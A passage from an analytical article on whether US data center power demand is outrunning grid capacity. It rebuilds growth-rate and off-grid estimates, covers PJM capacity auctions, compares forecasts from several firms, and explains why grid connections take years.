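Grid capacity has recently grown about twice as fast as Howden's average of 2% a year. Companies added 53 GW of new capacity in 2025, the most in any year since 2002, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). After retirements and other changes, net summer capacity rose by 50 GW, or 4.1%. By April 2026 it had reached 1,297 GW, 4.4% more than a year earlier.

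Solar made up 27 GW of the 2025 additions and batteries 15 GW. Excluding batteries from the totals lowers 2025 growth from 4.1% to 2.9%. The distinction matters because a four-hour battery can get a grid through an evening peak but can't power a data center all night.

For 2026, developers told the EIA at the start of the year that they planned to add 86 GW, which would be a record:

| Type | Planned for 2026 | Share of the total |
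|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 51% |
| Batteries | 24 GW | 28% |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 14% |
| Natural gas | 6.3 GW | 7% |

Plans of this kind often slip. The EIA (2026) later reported that battery operators completed 8.3 GW in the first half of 2026 and planned another 14 GW for the second. The total of 22.3 GW is already slightly below the original 24 GW. The wind total includes two offshore projects, in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, that were running late before the year began.

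With PJM's credits, the whole 86 GW would count as about 26 GW of firm capacity, nearly half of it from batteries. The real figure is probably higher, because developers planned 40% of the new solar capacity for Texas, where solar is more useful on long, hot afternoons than it is in PJM's winters.

Demand is rising too. According to the EIA, electricity sales to commercial customers grew 2.9% in 2025, compared with 2.2% for households and 0.7% for industry. The EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) reports that the country generated 6.8% more electricity in August 2026 than in August 2025, although generation in a single summer month depends heavily on the weather.

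Developers have responded by planning more gas plants, which get far more credit from PJM than solar does. Gas capacity under development rose 62% between 2024 and 2025, while wind capacity under development fell 14%, according to the American Public Power Association's *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026). Few of those gas plants will open in time to change the 2026 totals, which include only 6.3 GW of gas.

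## Does growing ten times faster mean that demand is outrunning supply?

For the country as a whole, data center demand has not outrun supply so far. At Howden's growth rate, data centers' power demand rose by about 64 GW between 2000 and 2025. US power plant capacity rose by about 470 GW over the same years, more than seven times as much. Demand grew ten times faster in percentage terms because it started from a very small base.

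### Growth rates and amounts

A growth rate is a percentage of the starting amount, so a high rate on a small base can add less than a low rate on a large one. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that in 2026 data center demand will more than double in Indiana, to 1.6 GW, and grow 35.9% in Texas, to 13.5 GW. Texas would therefore add about 3.6 GW and Indiana less than 1.6 GW, despite Indiana's higher growth rate.

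Arshad described data centers' power use as rising ten times as fast as grid capacity, which is correct as a comparison of rates. In 2025, data centers took 5 of every 100 units of US grid capacity. Growth of 19% would add 0.95 units to their demand, and growth of 2% would add 2 units to grid capacity, so data centers would take a little under half of the year's new capacity.

451 Research's figures imply that data center demand rose by about 13 GW in 2025, while net summer capacity rose by 50 GW.

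### When data centers would take all the new capacity

A quantity that keeps growing 19% a year adds more every year, so data centers' yearly addition eventually overtakes the grid's. Let *D* be data center demand, *C* grid capacity, and *g* the growth rate of each. Data centers add more than the grid does when

$$g_D D > g_C C, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{D}{C} > \frac{g_C}{g_D} = \frac{0.02}{0.19} \approx 10.5\%$$

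The data center share of capacity grows by a factor of 1.19/1.02 each year, or about 16.7%. Starting from 5% in 2025, it reaches 10.5% after

$$t = \frac{\ln(10.5/5)}{\ln(1.19/1.02)} \approx 4.8 \text{ years}$$

That puts the crossing point around 2030. The table applies Howden's two growth rates to 451 Research's 64.4 GW of demand and the EIA's 1,279 GW of capacity.

| Year | Data center demand (GW) | Grid capacity (GW) | Share | Demand added over the next year (GW) | Capacity added over the next year (GW) |
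|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 64 | 1,279 | 5.0% | 12.2 | 25.6 |
| 2026 | 77 | 1,305 | 5.9% | 14.6 | 26.1 |
| 2027 | 91 | 1,331 | 6.9% | 17.3 | 26.6 |
| 2028 | 109 | 1,357 | 8.0% | 20.6 | 27.1 |
| 2029 | 129 | 1,385 | 9.3% | 24.5 | 27.7 |
| 2030 | 154 | 1,412 | 10.9% | 29.2 | 28.2 |

Reaching the crossing point in 2030 would not by itself cause a shortage. The grid would still have nine times as much capacity as data centers need, and over the previous five years it would have added 133 GW while data center demand grew by 89 GW. Data centers' total growth since 2025 would not catch up with the grid's until about 2034. After 2030, though, each year's new plants would no longer cover that year's new data centers, even if no other customer needed more power. The difference would have to come from whatever spare capacity the grid has.

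If both growth rates continued, data centers would need every power plant in the country by about 2045, so one of the two rates has to change well before then.

Both growth rates are also rounded, so their true ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 instead of 9.5. The crossing share is the inverse of that ratio, so it could be between 7.7% and 13.5%, and the crossing could come 2.6 to 6.9 years after 2025.

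Other plausible growth rates shift the date much further. If demand grows 25% a year and capacity 4.1%, as in 2025, the crossing share is 16.4% and data centers reach it in about six and a half years. If demand grows only 10% a year, a reasonable long-run estimate for all data centers, and capacity grows 2%, the crossing share is 20% and they reach it in about 18 years.

### What the simple model leaves out

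Data centers share the grid with other customers, whom the model leaves out. Those other US customers used about as much electricity in 2023 as in 2016, so the omission mattered little in those years. It would matter more if electric cars, heat pumps and new factories raised their demand. These customers account for roughly 700 GW of the national peak, so growth of just 1% a year would take up about 7 GW of new capacity annually and move the crossing from 2030 to around 2028.

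The model partly accounts for retirements, because the 2% is growth after subtracting closed plants. But it assumes that owners will keep closing plants at the average pace of the past 25 years, and it counts a gigawatt of new solar as a full replacement for a gigawatt of coal.

Counting only firm capacity changes the answer the most. By the rough estimate based on PJM's credits, the country had about 1,030 GW of firm capacity in 2025, after growth of about 1% a year since 2000. Another year at that pace would add 10 GW, less than the 12 GW that data centers add in the table's first year, so on this measure they have already passed the crossing point.

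Developers are now building faster than that average. The 86 GW they planned for 2026 would count as about 26 GW of firm capacity, before retirements. Nationally, the grid also has more than 100 GW of firm capacity beyond the roughly 910 GW needed to cover 2025's peak demand of 759 GW plus a 20% reserve. This estimate is crude, and it may not be possible to transmit much of the surplus to where data centers need it.

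When customers draw power also matters. In a September 2025 presentation, Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, put the load factor of its data centers (their average draw divided by their highest draw) at about 90% (Blackwell 2025, *Data Center Forecasting*). For the US grid as a whole, it is about two thirds. A data center that averages 90 MW therefore peaks at about 100 MW, while a typical mix of customers with the same average peaks at about 135 MW. Data centers need less capacity for each unit of electricity they use, but they draw close to their peak both when the grid is busiest and through the night.

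Finally, the 5% may overstate how much power data centers actually draw. Blackwell (2026) told PJM in a letter that Dominion's data centers peaked at 4 GW in 2025, although the company had contracts for 9.8 GW at sites already connected. New sites take years to fill with computers, and customers reserve more power than they expect to use. If 451 Research's 64.4 GW is closer to contracted power than to actual draw, the true share is smaller. Starting from 2.5% instead of 5% would delay the crossing point by four and a half years.

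### A local shortage behind the national average

A region can use another's surplus electricity only if there are lines to carry it. A national total counts all power plants as if those lines existed. Data centers are also unusually concentrated. PJM (2025) estimated that its territory held about 40% of US data centers, while the power plants there make up only about 15% of national capacity.

In PJM, new data center demand could exceed new capacity, the reverse of the national result. If 40% of the 12.2 GW in the table's first year went to PJM, data centers there would add 4.9 GW of demand, while capacity growing at the national rate of 2% would add 3.9 GW.

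PJM's capacity has grown by 0.1% a year, far more slowly than 2%. Plants in the region could supply 191.3 GW for the year starting in June 2018 and will be able to supply 193.4 GW for the year starting in June 2028, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Total supply, which includes imports and customers who are paid to cut their use, fell from 207.8 to 202.3 GW over the same period.

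PJM buys firm capacity through auctions, in which plant owners promise that their plants will be available in a later year. PJM (2026) announced in July 2026 that it had secured 149,182 MW for the year starting in June 2028, 6,831 MW less than its reliability standard requires. The previous auction fell short by about 6,500 MW, the first time the whole region had missed the standard. PJM blamed that earlier shortfall on both a surge in data center demand and supply chain problems.

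A price cap, agreed with the states' governors and federal regulators, limited what PJM could pay. Higher prices might have encouraged more building over time, but they could not have covered the shortfall in this auction. Suppliers offered only about 1,300 MW more than PJM bought, so taking every offer would still have left the region more than 5,500 MW short.

PJM expects a reserve of 14.7% above peak demand, against a target of 20%. It describes the result as thinner reserves and more risk, but the shortfall does not mean that there will be blackouts. The same reserve would have met the target for the year starting in June 2021, which was 14.7%.

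The causes are clearer in megawatts than in percentages. In the auction for the year starting in June 2026, PJM attracted nearly 2,700 MW of new plants and upgrades, while its forecast of peak demand rose by more than 5,400 MW. The most recent auction brought in just 525 MW of new firm capacity. Coal capacity fell by 2,941 MW, mainly because owners closed plants or converted them to gas.

That auction also shows that a change in accounting can look like growth in demand. PJM's requirement rose by 3,613 MW from one auction to the next, but only about 1,300 MW of the increase came from higher forecast demand. The rest came from a change in the factor PJM uses to convert peak demand into a requirement for firm capacity. Higher credits for existing plants also raised supply, so the shortfall grew by only about 300 MW.

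Large customers, mostly data centers, account for all of the growth in peak demand that PJM forecasts between 2026 and 2031. According to the research firm Modo Energy, they add 35.1 GW while total peak demand rises by 34.6 GW, because demand from everyone else falls slightly.

Such forecasts could be inflated, since developers often ask several utilities for power but build in only one place. PJM tries to allow for this. According to Mooney's *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), only projects with firm commitments can affect the auctions. PJM assumes that each project takes at least three years to reach full demand and will use 70% of its final capacity unless there is evidence for more. The forecast for summer 2029 was about 4,600 MW lower than the previous year's, but the region still fell short in July.

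Within PJM, demand is even more concentrated. At the July 2025 peak, data centers drew about 8,170 MW across the zones for which PJM (2026) published metered figures, and 5,563 MW of that was in the Dominion zone, which covers northern Virginia. Dominion's data center load equals 26% of the firm capacity that suppliers in the zone sold in the latest auction. Dominion's chief executive said in October 2025 that data centers take more than 25% of the company's sales in Virginia (S&P Global, 2025). The zone is far past 10.5% and depends on lines from its neighbors. PJM found that delayed upgrades to those lines had significantly affected how much power the zone can count on importing.

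Reports about PJM sometimes confuse totals with additions too. ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035* covers a December 2025 study by the research firm BloombergNEF. The article compares 31 GW of data center capacity in PJM by 2030 with 28.7 GW of new generation and concludes that there is virtually no buffer. But the 31 GW includes data centers that already have power. Those drew 8 GW in July 2025, so growth is at most 23 GW. There could still be no buffer, because the new generation may include a lot of solar and wind, but comparing these two figures doesn't show that.

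### How quickly 5% stops being small

Howden's comparison makes the national shortage look worse than it has been so far. It is a better guide to the future, because even growth well below 19% a year would soon make data centers one of the grid's largest uses. BloombergNEF now expects them to need 194 GW by 2035, or 20% of US power (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). If BloombergNEF counts demand roughly as 451 Research does, rising from 64.4 GW to 194 GW by then would take growth of less than 12% a year.

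Long-range forecasts of data center demand are unstable. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 rose from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December 2025, an increase of about 36% in eight months. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that data center demand in PJM's territory could grow by 70 GW by 2038. That is more than a third of the region's present supply.

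Planners have little time to see which forecast is right. Data center demand took 25 years to grow from 0.1% to 5% of US grid capacity, and at Howden's rates it would reach 10% in another four and a half years.

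## How did Howden reach 58% of power from off the grid by 2030?

Howden also calculated how much off-grid power data centers would need to keep their share of grid capacity from rising. Arshad reported that they could stay at their 2025 share of about 5% through 2030 "at current growth rates" only if they got up to 58% of their power, roughly 110 GW, from off the grid. Howden considers that unlikely. The 58% describes a hypothetical case, though readers could easily mistake it for a forecast.

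In practice, power from off the grid means on-site generation. Howden's 58% is a share of all the power data centers would need in 2030, including at sites that run on grid power today. If 110 GW is 58%, the total is about 190 GW, which is 125 GW more than the 2025 total of 64.4 GW. Existing sites will mostly stay on the grid, so on-site plants would have to supply 110 GW of the 125 GW increase, or nearly 90%.

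Current plans fall well short of Howden's 58%. S&P Global counts 180 GW of power supply that developers plan to put beside data centers, but expects only about 50 GW of it within five years.

### Rebuilding the calculation

If data centers keep a constant share of grid capacity, the grid power they can use grows only as fast as the grid does. Everything above that has to come from somewhere else. With *g* again standing for yearly growth, *D* for data center demand and *C* for grid capacity, the off-grid share after five years is

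$$1 - \frac{(1+g_C)^5}{(1+g_D)^5}$$

If demand grows 19% a year and grid capacity 2%, Howden's averages since 2000, the share of power from off the grid after five years would be 1 − 1.02⁵/1.19⁵, or about 54%. Demand would rise from 64.4 to 154 GW, the grid would supply 71 GW, and the other 83 GW would have to come from off the grid.

The percentage is close to Howden's, but 83 GW is well below Howden's 110 GW. Rounding in the growth rates doesn't explain the difference, because even rates of 19.5% and 1.5% would give an off-grid share of only 56%. With the grid growing 2% a year, demand would have to grow about 21% a year for the share to reach 58%, and off-grid power would still be only 98 GW.

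Both of Howden's figures follow if "current growth rates" means recent rates instead of averages since 2000. Grid power to data centers has grown 23% or 24% a year since 2020, and net summer capacity grew 4.1% in 2025.

| Yearly growth of demand and of grid capacity | Demand in 2030 | Grid power at a 5% share | Off-grid power | Off-grid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% and 2% (averages since 2000) | 154 GW | 71 GW | 83 GW | 54% |
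| 21.3% and 2% | 169 GW | 71 GW | 98 GW | 58% |
| 24% and 4.1% (recent rates) | 189 GW | 79 GW | 110 GW | 58% |
| 23.3% and 2% (demand as 451 Research forecasts it) | 183 GW | 71 GW | 112 GW | 61% |

Anyone can match two published figures by adjusting two growth rates, so the fit alone is weak evidence. It is somewhat stronger because data centers and the grid have actually grown at the rates that fit. Even allowing for rounding in Howden's figures, grid capacity would have to grow at least 3% a year to match them if demand started at 64.4 GW. With 2% growth, Howden would have had to start from about 72 GW to get both figures. The 58% probably does not follow from the 19% and 2%, although *Fortune* printed it one section below them.

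Howden could also have taken its 2030 total from another forecast. 451 Research expects data centers to need 183.2 GW in 2030, according to S&P Global, which is close to the implied 190 GW. This is plausible because ServerNews named S&P Global as one of Howden's sources. But extending the past five years' growth by another five gives almost the same total, so the similarity doesn't prove that Howden used the forecast. The 183.2 GW is also a forecast of demand for grid power, so it would be an odd starting point for a scenario in which more than half of the power comes from off the grid.

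### The 5% ceiling

No physical limit keeps data centers to 5% of grid capacity. They used about 2% in 2020, and in Dominion's part of Virginia they already use several times the national share.

If data centers' share of grid capacity stays constant, they don't use up capacity that other customers need or cut into the reserve for breakdowns. This justifies the ceiling only if the other customers' needs grow as fast as the grid, and for most of the past two decades they have not. A fixed share would also have been very strict in 2025. Data centers added about 13 GW that year, while a 5% share of the 50 GW added to the grid would have given them 2.5 GW.

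In Howden's scenario, data centers get 5% of grid capacity, which supplies 42% of their power. If that share rose to 8% by 2030, the grid would supply 42% × 8/5, or 67%. Off-grid power would fall from 58% of the total to 33%, or from 110 GW to about 62 GW, not far above the 50 GW that S&P Global expects developers to build. With about 12% of grid capacity, data centers would need no off-grid power.

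The assumed growth rates matter about as much as the ceiling. The table shows the off-grid share in 2030 for several combinations, starting from 5% in 2025.

| Demand growth per year | Grid grows 2%, share stays at 5% | Grid grows 2%, share rises to 8% | Grid grows 4%, share stays at 5% | Grid grows 4%, share rises to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | none | 24% | none |
| 14% | 43% | 8% | 37% | none |
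| 19% | 54% | 26% | 49% | 18% |
| 24% | 62% | 40% | 58% | 34% |

Howden's 58% is near the top of this range. That fits the words "up to" in Arshad's account, which suggest that Howden also calculated lower figures.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that a gigawatt of new grid capacity is a gigawatt data centers can use. Firm capacity grows more slowly than total capacity, so capping data centers at 5% of firm capacity would leave them less grid power and raise the off-grid share.

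### What forecasters expect

Whether 190 GW by 2030 seems realistic depends on which forecast you compare it with. Forecasters use different units and end years, and they disagree on how much power data centers need today.

451 Research tracks individual sites and forecasts how much grid power they will need. In June 2025, it forecast demand of 117.1 GW in 2030. It raised that forecast to 134.4 GW in October 2025, as S&P Global reported, and to 183.2 GW in April 2026, 56% above the June 2025 figure.

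The same group also forecasts electricity use. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 366 TWh for 2025 and 728 TWh for 2030. Use would therefore double, while power demand nearly triples in the April forecast, probably because the TWh forecast is older. Averaged over the year, 366 TWh is 42 GW, or 72% of the 58 GW that 451 Research forecast for 2025 in June of that year. For 2030, 728 TWh averages 83 GW, or 71% of the 117.1 GW in the same June forecast. The TWh figures are therefore consistent with the June forecast, and neither reflects the later increases.

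In *Powering Intelligence 2026*, a report from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded largely by utilities, Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) expect data centers to use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. They built low, medium and high scenarios from state-level data on data centers in operation, under construction and announced. Their range for 2030 is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios.

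If total US electricity generation grows 2% a year, from 4,430 TWh in 2025 to about 4,890 TWh in 2030, EPRI's range is 440 to 830 TWh. If data centers draw half of Howden's 190 GW on average, as Lawrence Berkeley assumed in its forecasts, they use about 830 TWh, the top of EPRI's range. If they draw 71%, as 451 Research's figures suggest, they use 1,180 TWh, or 24% of all US electricity.

The growth in Howden's scenario, though, is near the middle of EPRI's range. EPRI expects data centers' electricity use to grow to between 2.2 and 4.2 times its present level, and Howden's total is 2.9 times the 2025 figure. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much electricity data centers use now. If they run at half of full power, Howden's 64.4 GW for 2025 comes to 282 TWh a year, or 6.4% of US electricity, already well above the 4% to 5% that Wilson and colleagues start from.

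The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie expects US data center capacity to reach 110 GW by 2030, according to Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion*. Howden expects that much from off-grid power alone. Wood Mackenzie expects grid-connected capacity to nearly quadruple in four years, even after allowing for projects that fail. If the 110 GW is the result of that growth, capacity today is slightly under 30 GW, less than half of 451 Research's figure. Wood Mackenzie therefore expects faster growth than Howden but a lower total. With a 110 GW total and a grid growing 2% a year, holding data centers to 5% of grid capacity would require about 39 GW of off-grid power, or 35% of the total.

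The International Energy Agency bases its forecast on how many servers manufacturers are likely to ship. In *Energy and AI*, from April 2025, it expected US data centers to use roughly 420 TWh in 2030, more than double its estimate for 2024. That is just under the low end of EPRI's range, but the agency published it before most of the recent increases in other forecasts. A big advantage of this method is that an announced data center adds nothing to the forecast unless somebody makes the servers to fill it. But the method depends on how well chip and server makers can predict their own sales.

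BloombergNEF's figure of 194 GW is close to Howden's 190 GW, but it is for 2035, not 2030. If demand grew at a constant percentage rate from 64.4 GW in 2025 to 194 GW in 2035, it would reach about 112 GW in 2030. BloombergNEF has raised its US forecast faster than any other forecaster cited here. James reported that its July 2026 figure was 83% higher than the one it had published seven months earlier.

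A second BloombergNEF forecast, *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), puts global data center demand at 2,354 TWh in 2035, almost four times the present level and 7% of global electricity demand. Comparing these figures with Howden's requires converting the units and adjusting for the difference in region.

| Forecaster | Forecast for US data centers | Year | Earlier forecasts for the same year |
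|---|---|---|---|
| 451 Research | 183.2 GW of grid power | 2030 | 117.1 GW (June 2025), 134.4 GW (October 2025) |
| Wilson and colleagues (EPRI) | 9% to 17% of electricity use | 2030 | A range about 38% lower |
| Wood Mackenzie | 110 GW of capacity | 2030 | – |
| International Energy Agency | About 420 TWh of electricity use | 2030 | – |
| BloombergNEF | 194 GW, 20% of US power | 2035 | About 78 GW (April 2025), 106 GW (December 2025) |

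The property firm JLL has one of the more cautious outlooks. Its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* forecasts roughly 100 GW of new data center capacity worldwide between 2026 and 2030, or growth of 14% a year. Howden's scenario has 125 GW of new demand in the United States alone. JLL's figure may leave out cooling, since property firms often count only the power that reaches the computers. Adding a third for cooling would raise the worldwide figure to about 133 GW, slightly more than Howden's figure for the United States.

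### Requests that may never become data centers

Forecasts based on developers' plans can be too high because requesting power costs little compared with building a data center. A company that wants one 300 MW site may apply to four utilities to find out which can serve it soonest. A forecaster who adds up those requests would count 1,200 MW of new demand, though the company will build only 300 MW. Other applicants have no tenant yet and hope to sell the land with its place in the queue.

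Such requests also delay serious ones, because engineers have to study an application before anyone knows whether the project is real. In a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini (2026), 76% of power executives worldwide complained of lengthy connection studies.

BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) covers two kinds of rules that regulators can use to discourage speculation. Under maturity requirements, developers must show that a project has reached a certain stage, for example that they control the land. Under financial commitments, they must put up money to stay in the queue. BloombergNEF says maturity requirements are simple to impose and easy to meet. They will therefore remove only the least serious applicants, so deposits probably deter more speculation, although a large technology company can afford to pay deposits in several places.

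The consulting firm Rystad Energy reviewed the announced data center projects one by one. It concludes in its *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) that over half of the power they would need is unlikely to materialize by 2035. Rystad expects data centers to use 4% of the world's electricity by then, compared with BloombergNEF's forecast of 7%.

Rystad's finding counts against forecasts that simply add up announced projects, but much less against those that already discount them. If developers announce 200 GW and half of it fails, the remaining 100 GW would still slightly exceed a forecast of 90 GW. Wood Mackenzie and PJM both discount announcements, and PJM lets only projects with firm commitments affect its auctions. It is harder to tell how large a discount 451 Research applies to its 183.2 GW.

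Rystad blames the failures on queues for grid connections, waits for equipment and slow permits, rather than a lack of interest in computing. In Capgemini's survey, 78% of data center leaders named the time it takes to build grid infrastructure as the critical constraint. If they are right, much of the missing demand will still come, but late. The effect on Howden's 2030 scenario is the same whether a data center is delayed or never built, because one that hasn't opened needs no power from on or off the grid. Howden's calculation leaves out delay as a third way to close the gap, alongside more on-site generation and a larger share of the grid.

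Some people who would profit from high demand also doubt the highest forecasts. Chris Taylor, who runs the battery developer GridStor, told S&P Global he would "take the under" on 451 Research's estimate, but added that even the low end was "a shockingly large number".

### Why most forecasts have gone up anyway

Despite these doubts, most of the recent revisions have been upward. 451 Research, EPRI and BloombergNEF all raised their forecasts by more than half, and all but EPRI did so within a year. One reason is that forecasts have to count new projects as well as dropouts. David Pickering of Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm, expects some projects to drop out and others to run late, but he says in *AI Data Center Boom Poses Challenges for Power Generation* that "new projects are sure to be added".

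Three increases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the forecasters watch the same industry. When a technology company announces a 1 GW campus, the campus can enter every project database within weeks. If the company then cancels it, every forecast that counted it will contain the same error. Some forecasts have also fallen. PJM's latest revision, for example, lowered its forecast for summer 2029 by about 4,600 MW. Demand has fallen short of forecasts before, including the EPA's projection of more than 100 TWh by 2011.

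Comparing forecasts with actual results is more useful than comparing them with each other. Demand at the end of 2025 was 64.4 GW, 11% higher than 451 Research had forecast that June, which is a large error for a forecast only six months ahead. But this is only one year's result, and part of the 64.4 GW may be power that data centers have contracted for but don't yet draw.

Howden's scenario also gets harder to meet each year. At 24% annual growth, data centers would add about 15 GW in 2026, slightly more than in 2025, but almost 37 GW in 2030. The first test will be the 2026 total, which would have to reach about 80 GW. In October 2025, 451 Research forecast 75.8 GW for that year.

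## Why does the grid take longer to build than a data center?

How quickly utilities can connect new sites will partly determine whether data centers reach 80 GW of power demand in 2026. A data center usually has one owner, who can pay for it and build it on a single plot of land. The grid upgrade it requires may need the consent of state regulators, a regional grid operator and several utilities, and a new line may cross hundreds of properties.

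### Gramlich's argument

Osmonbekov wrote in September that companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta can finance and build data centers faster than the country can build the power plants and lines to supply them. Gramlich said the grid takes longer because utilities have to study how thousands of connected parts will work together, and because they are out of practice at building after some 25 years of little growth.

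The studies are necessary because a new customer affects equipment far from its own site. Electricity spreads over every available path, so a data center that draws 300 MW changes the flow on distant lines. Planners also have to keep the system running when any single line or large plant fails. Suppose two parallel lines can carry 500 MW each and together bring 450 MW to a town. A data center that adds 100 MW raises the total to 550 MW, which the two lines can easily carry together. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 550 MW and overheats, so the utility must build more capacity before it can connect the data center.

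Engineers repeat this test for many possible failures, seasons and hours. They also check what happens if the data center suddenly stops drawing power. In July 2024, data centers drawing about 1,500 MW in northern Virginia switched to backup power after repeated faults on a single line, according to NERC.

Applications affect each other too. If a substation has 200 MW to spare and three developers each ask for 100 MW, the third will need a new transformer. If the first developer then drops out, the third no longer needs one, and the engineers have to redo the study.

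Gramlich traces the lack of practice to the 1980s and 1990s, when utilities expanded the grid so much that they had capacity left over. From 2000 to 2023, demand did not grow as it had in the decades when households were buying kitchen appliances and air conditioners. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, utilities and regulators designed their forecasting methods, reliability standards and ways of dividing costs for gradual, predictable growth, but data centers are arriving faster and in larger sizes.

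Lost practice is harder to prove as a cause of delay than the need for studies. The small number of new high-voltage lines fits this explanation, but disputes over permits and costs could also account for it. Companies added 53 GW of power plants and batteries in 2025, so the people who build solar farms are clearly in practice. But independent developers did much of that work, and a data center's connection depends on the utility's own engineers and crews.

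Gramlich estimates that data centers account for about half of the growth in US electricity demand, with electric vehicles, electric heating and new factories making up the rest. Household electricity sales rose 2.2% in 2025, which is consistent with that estimate. But PJM expects large customers to account for all of its growth in peak demand through 2031. If Gramlich's national estimate is right, utilities would have a lot to build even if the data center boom ended.

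Forecasts are also changing faster than anyone can build. NERC now expects peak demand to grow by 224 GW over ten years, 69% more than the roughly 133 GW it forecast a year earlier. A utility that had just begun planning a line based on the older forecast would have had to reconsider it within a year.

### How a large customer gets a grid connection

Lawrence Berkeley tracks how long power plants wait for a connection, but no comparable national record exists for large customers. Most of the available wait times come from property firms, developers and equipment buyers.

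A developer first sends the utility a request that gives the site's location, how much power it will need and from what date. The utility may ask for a deposit and proof that the developer controls the land.

Engineering studies come next. Howland (2026) reported in November, in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, that PJM has proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review. One year is PJM's goal, so developers can't count on it yet.

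If the study shows that the grid needs new equipment, the utility and the developer sign an agreement about what to build and who pays. Burke told Osmonbekov that utilities don't want to be left with the cost if a data center never opens, so they are asking developers for more money. For the same reason, a utility rarely orders expensive equipment before the developer has committed.

The wait for that equipment can be long. Medium-voltage switchgear, the switches and breakers that control and protect circuits, often takes 40 to 60 weeks or more, Brennan Church of the data center developer Hut 8 told the trade publication Construction Owners. Large transformers, which change the voltage between high-voltage lines and local equipment, take 128 to 144 weeks, according to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Introl sells services to data centers, so its figure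 is best treated as approximate. But the investment firm Janus Henderson also reports waits of years and says that many projects with excellent queue positions have stalled because the equipment doesn't exist yet or is going elsewhere.

Transformer makers added 86 gigavolt-amperes of capacity in 2025 (one gigavolt-ampere can carry roughly a gigawatt). Rystad Energy expects yearly additions to approach 160 gigavolt-amperes by 2028, with the United States driving nearly 40% of the expansion. This could shorten the wait for transformers, but not for a utility that needs one next year.

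Permits and construction come next, partly overlapping with the wait for equipment. S&P Global estimates one to two years for a data center's permits and 12 to 14 months for construction. The utility needs separate permits for its substation or line. The property firm CBRE reports in *High Demand, Power Availability Delays Lead to Record Data Center Construction* (2023) that new or upgraded transmission lines add one to four years if the site requires them.

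Finally, crews test the equipment and energize the site, often in stages as it fills with computers. According to Church, they can't start until every part has arrived.

| Step | Reported duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request and engineering studies | One year, if regulators accept PJM's proposal | Howland |
| Agreement and payment | Varies with the negotiation | – |
| Switchgear | 40 to 60 weeks or more | Construction Owners |
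| Large transformers | 128 to 144 weeks | Introl |
| Permits for the data center | One to two years | S&P Global |
| New or upgraded lines | One to four years added | CBRE |
| Testing and energizing | Often in stages | – |

A one-year study followed by a 30- to 33-month wait for a transformer takes 42 to 45 months, before crews have installed anything. This is close to the average wait JLL reports for primary data center markets, which is more than four years.

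*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) presents JLL's figure of four years as the national average wait, but that figure is for the busiest markets, where waits are probably longer than elsewhere. CBRE's 2026 outlook gives two to four years as common in core US markets, according to the trade magazine Area Development. *Comparing Highlights from the Latest CBRE, JLL 'State of the Market' Reports* (Data Center Frontier, 2024) notes that connections in Virginia had already taken as long as four years before Dominion lengthened the wait for new projects.

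A data center's size also affects how long it waits for a connection. An expert interviewed by Sustainability Magazine (2026) used the same phrase as Gramlich, "a mismatch in timing". Data center companies wanted power within two or three years, but a 100 MW site can't get a connection in two years.

### Power plants and transmission lines

Power plants wait in a separate queue while engineers check whether the lines can carry their output. At the end of 2025, plants and batteries with more than 2,060 GW of capacity were waiting to connect, according to Lawrence Berkeley figures cited by Quartz (2026). That is about 1.6 times the existing US fleet's net summer capacity of 1,279 GW, though Quartz calls it about double.

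Most of those plants will never open. Only 13% of the capacity in connection requests submitted from 2000 to 2019 has reached commercial operation. Osmonbekov, also citing Lawrence Berkeley's research, reports that the projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from connection request to commercial operation. That median excludes projects that developers abandoned, and it doesn't directly measure how long data centers wait.

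A new power plant goes through similar steps. Its developer asks for a grid connection, waits for studies, signs an agreement, buys equipment, gets permits and builds. Gas plants and onshore wind farms may commonly take around six years from planning to completion, according to S&P Global.

Waiting for turbines is now one of the main delays for gas plants. Manufacturers' order books are full for three years, and the largest have committed their production to 2028 and beyond, according to Rystad. A developer who ordered a turbine at the end of 2026 would receive it around the end of 2029, and would still have to install and test it. The consulting firm Deloitte expects gas plants without equipment contracts to open no earlier than the 2030s.

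Transmission lines usually take longest. A regional planner first has to show that a line is needed, and the utilities have to agree on how to share its cost. The builder then chooses a route, applies for permits in each state, and buys land or the right to cross it. One landowner or county that objects can delay the whole line, whereas a solar developer who can't get one field may be able to use another. Transmission typically takes 10 years to develop, compared with 5 for generation, according to *Power Delayed* (2025), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future.

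CBRE's range of one to four years for lines is much shorter because it measures how long a data center is delayed and includes upgrades to existing lines, which already have a route.

| Project | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, construction only | 12 to 18 months | Marsh |
| Data center, permits and construction | About two to three years | S&P Global |
| Customer's grid connection in a primary market | More than four years | JLL |
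| Power plant, from connection request to operation | Five years (median) | Osmonbekov |
| Gas plant, from planning to completion | About six years | S&P Global |
| New transmission line | 10 years | *Power Delayed* |

A data center may need only a transformer and a short connection if the region has spare firm capacity and the nearby lines can carry the extra load. Otherwise, it may have to wait for a new power plant or a long transmission line. This is why waits differ so much between sites only a few miles apart.

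### A finished building without power

Suppose a developer requests power on the day construction starts. The building takes 18 months and the grid upgrade takes 60, so the data center stands without full power for 42 months. More generally,

$$\text{months without full power} = T_{\text{grid}} - T_{\text{building}} - H$$

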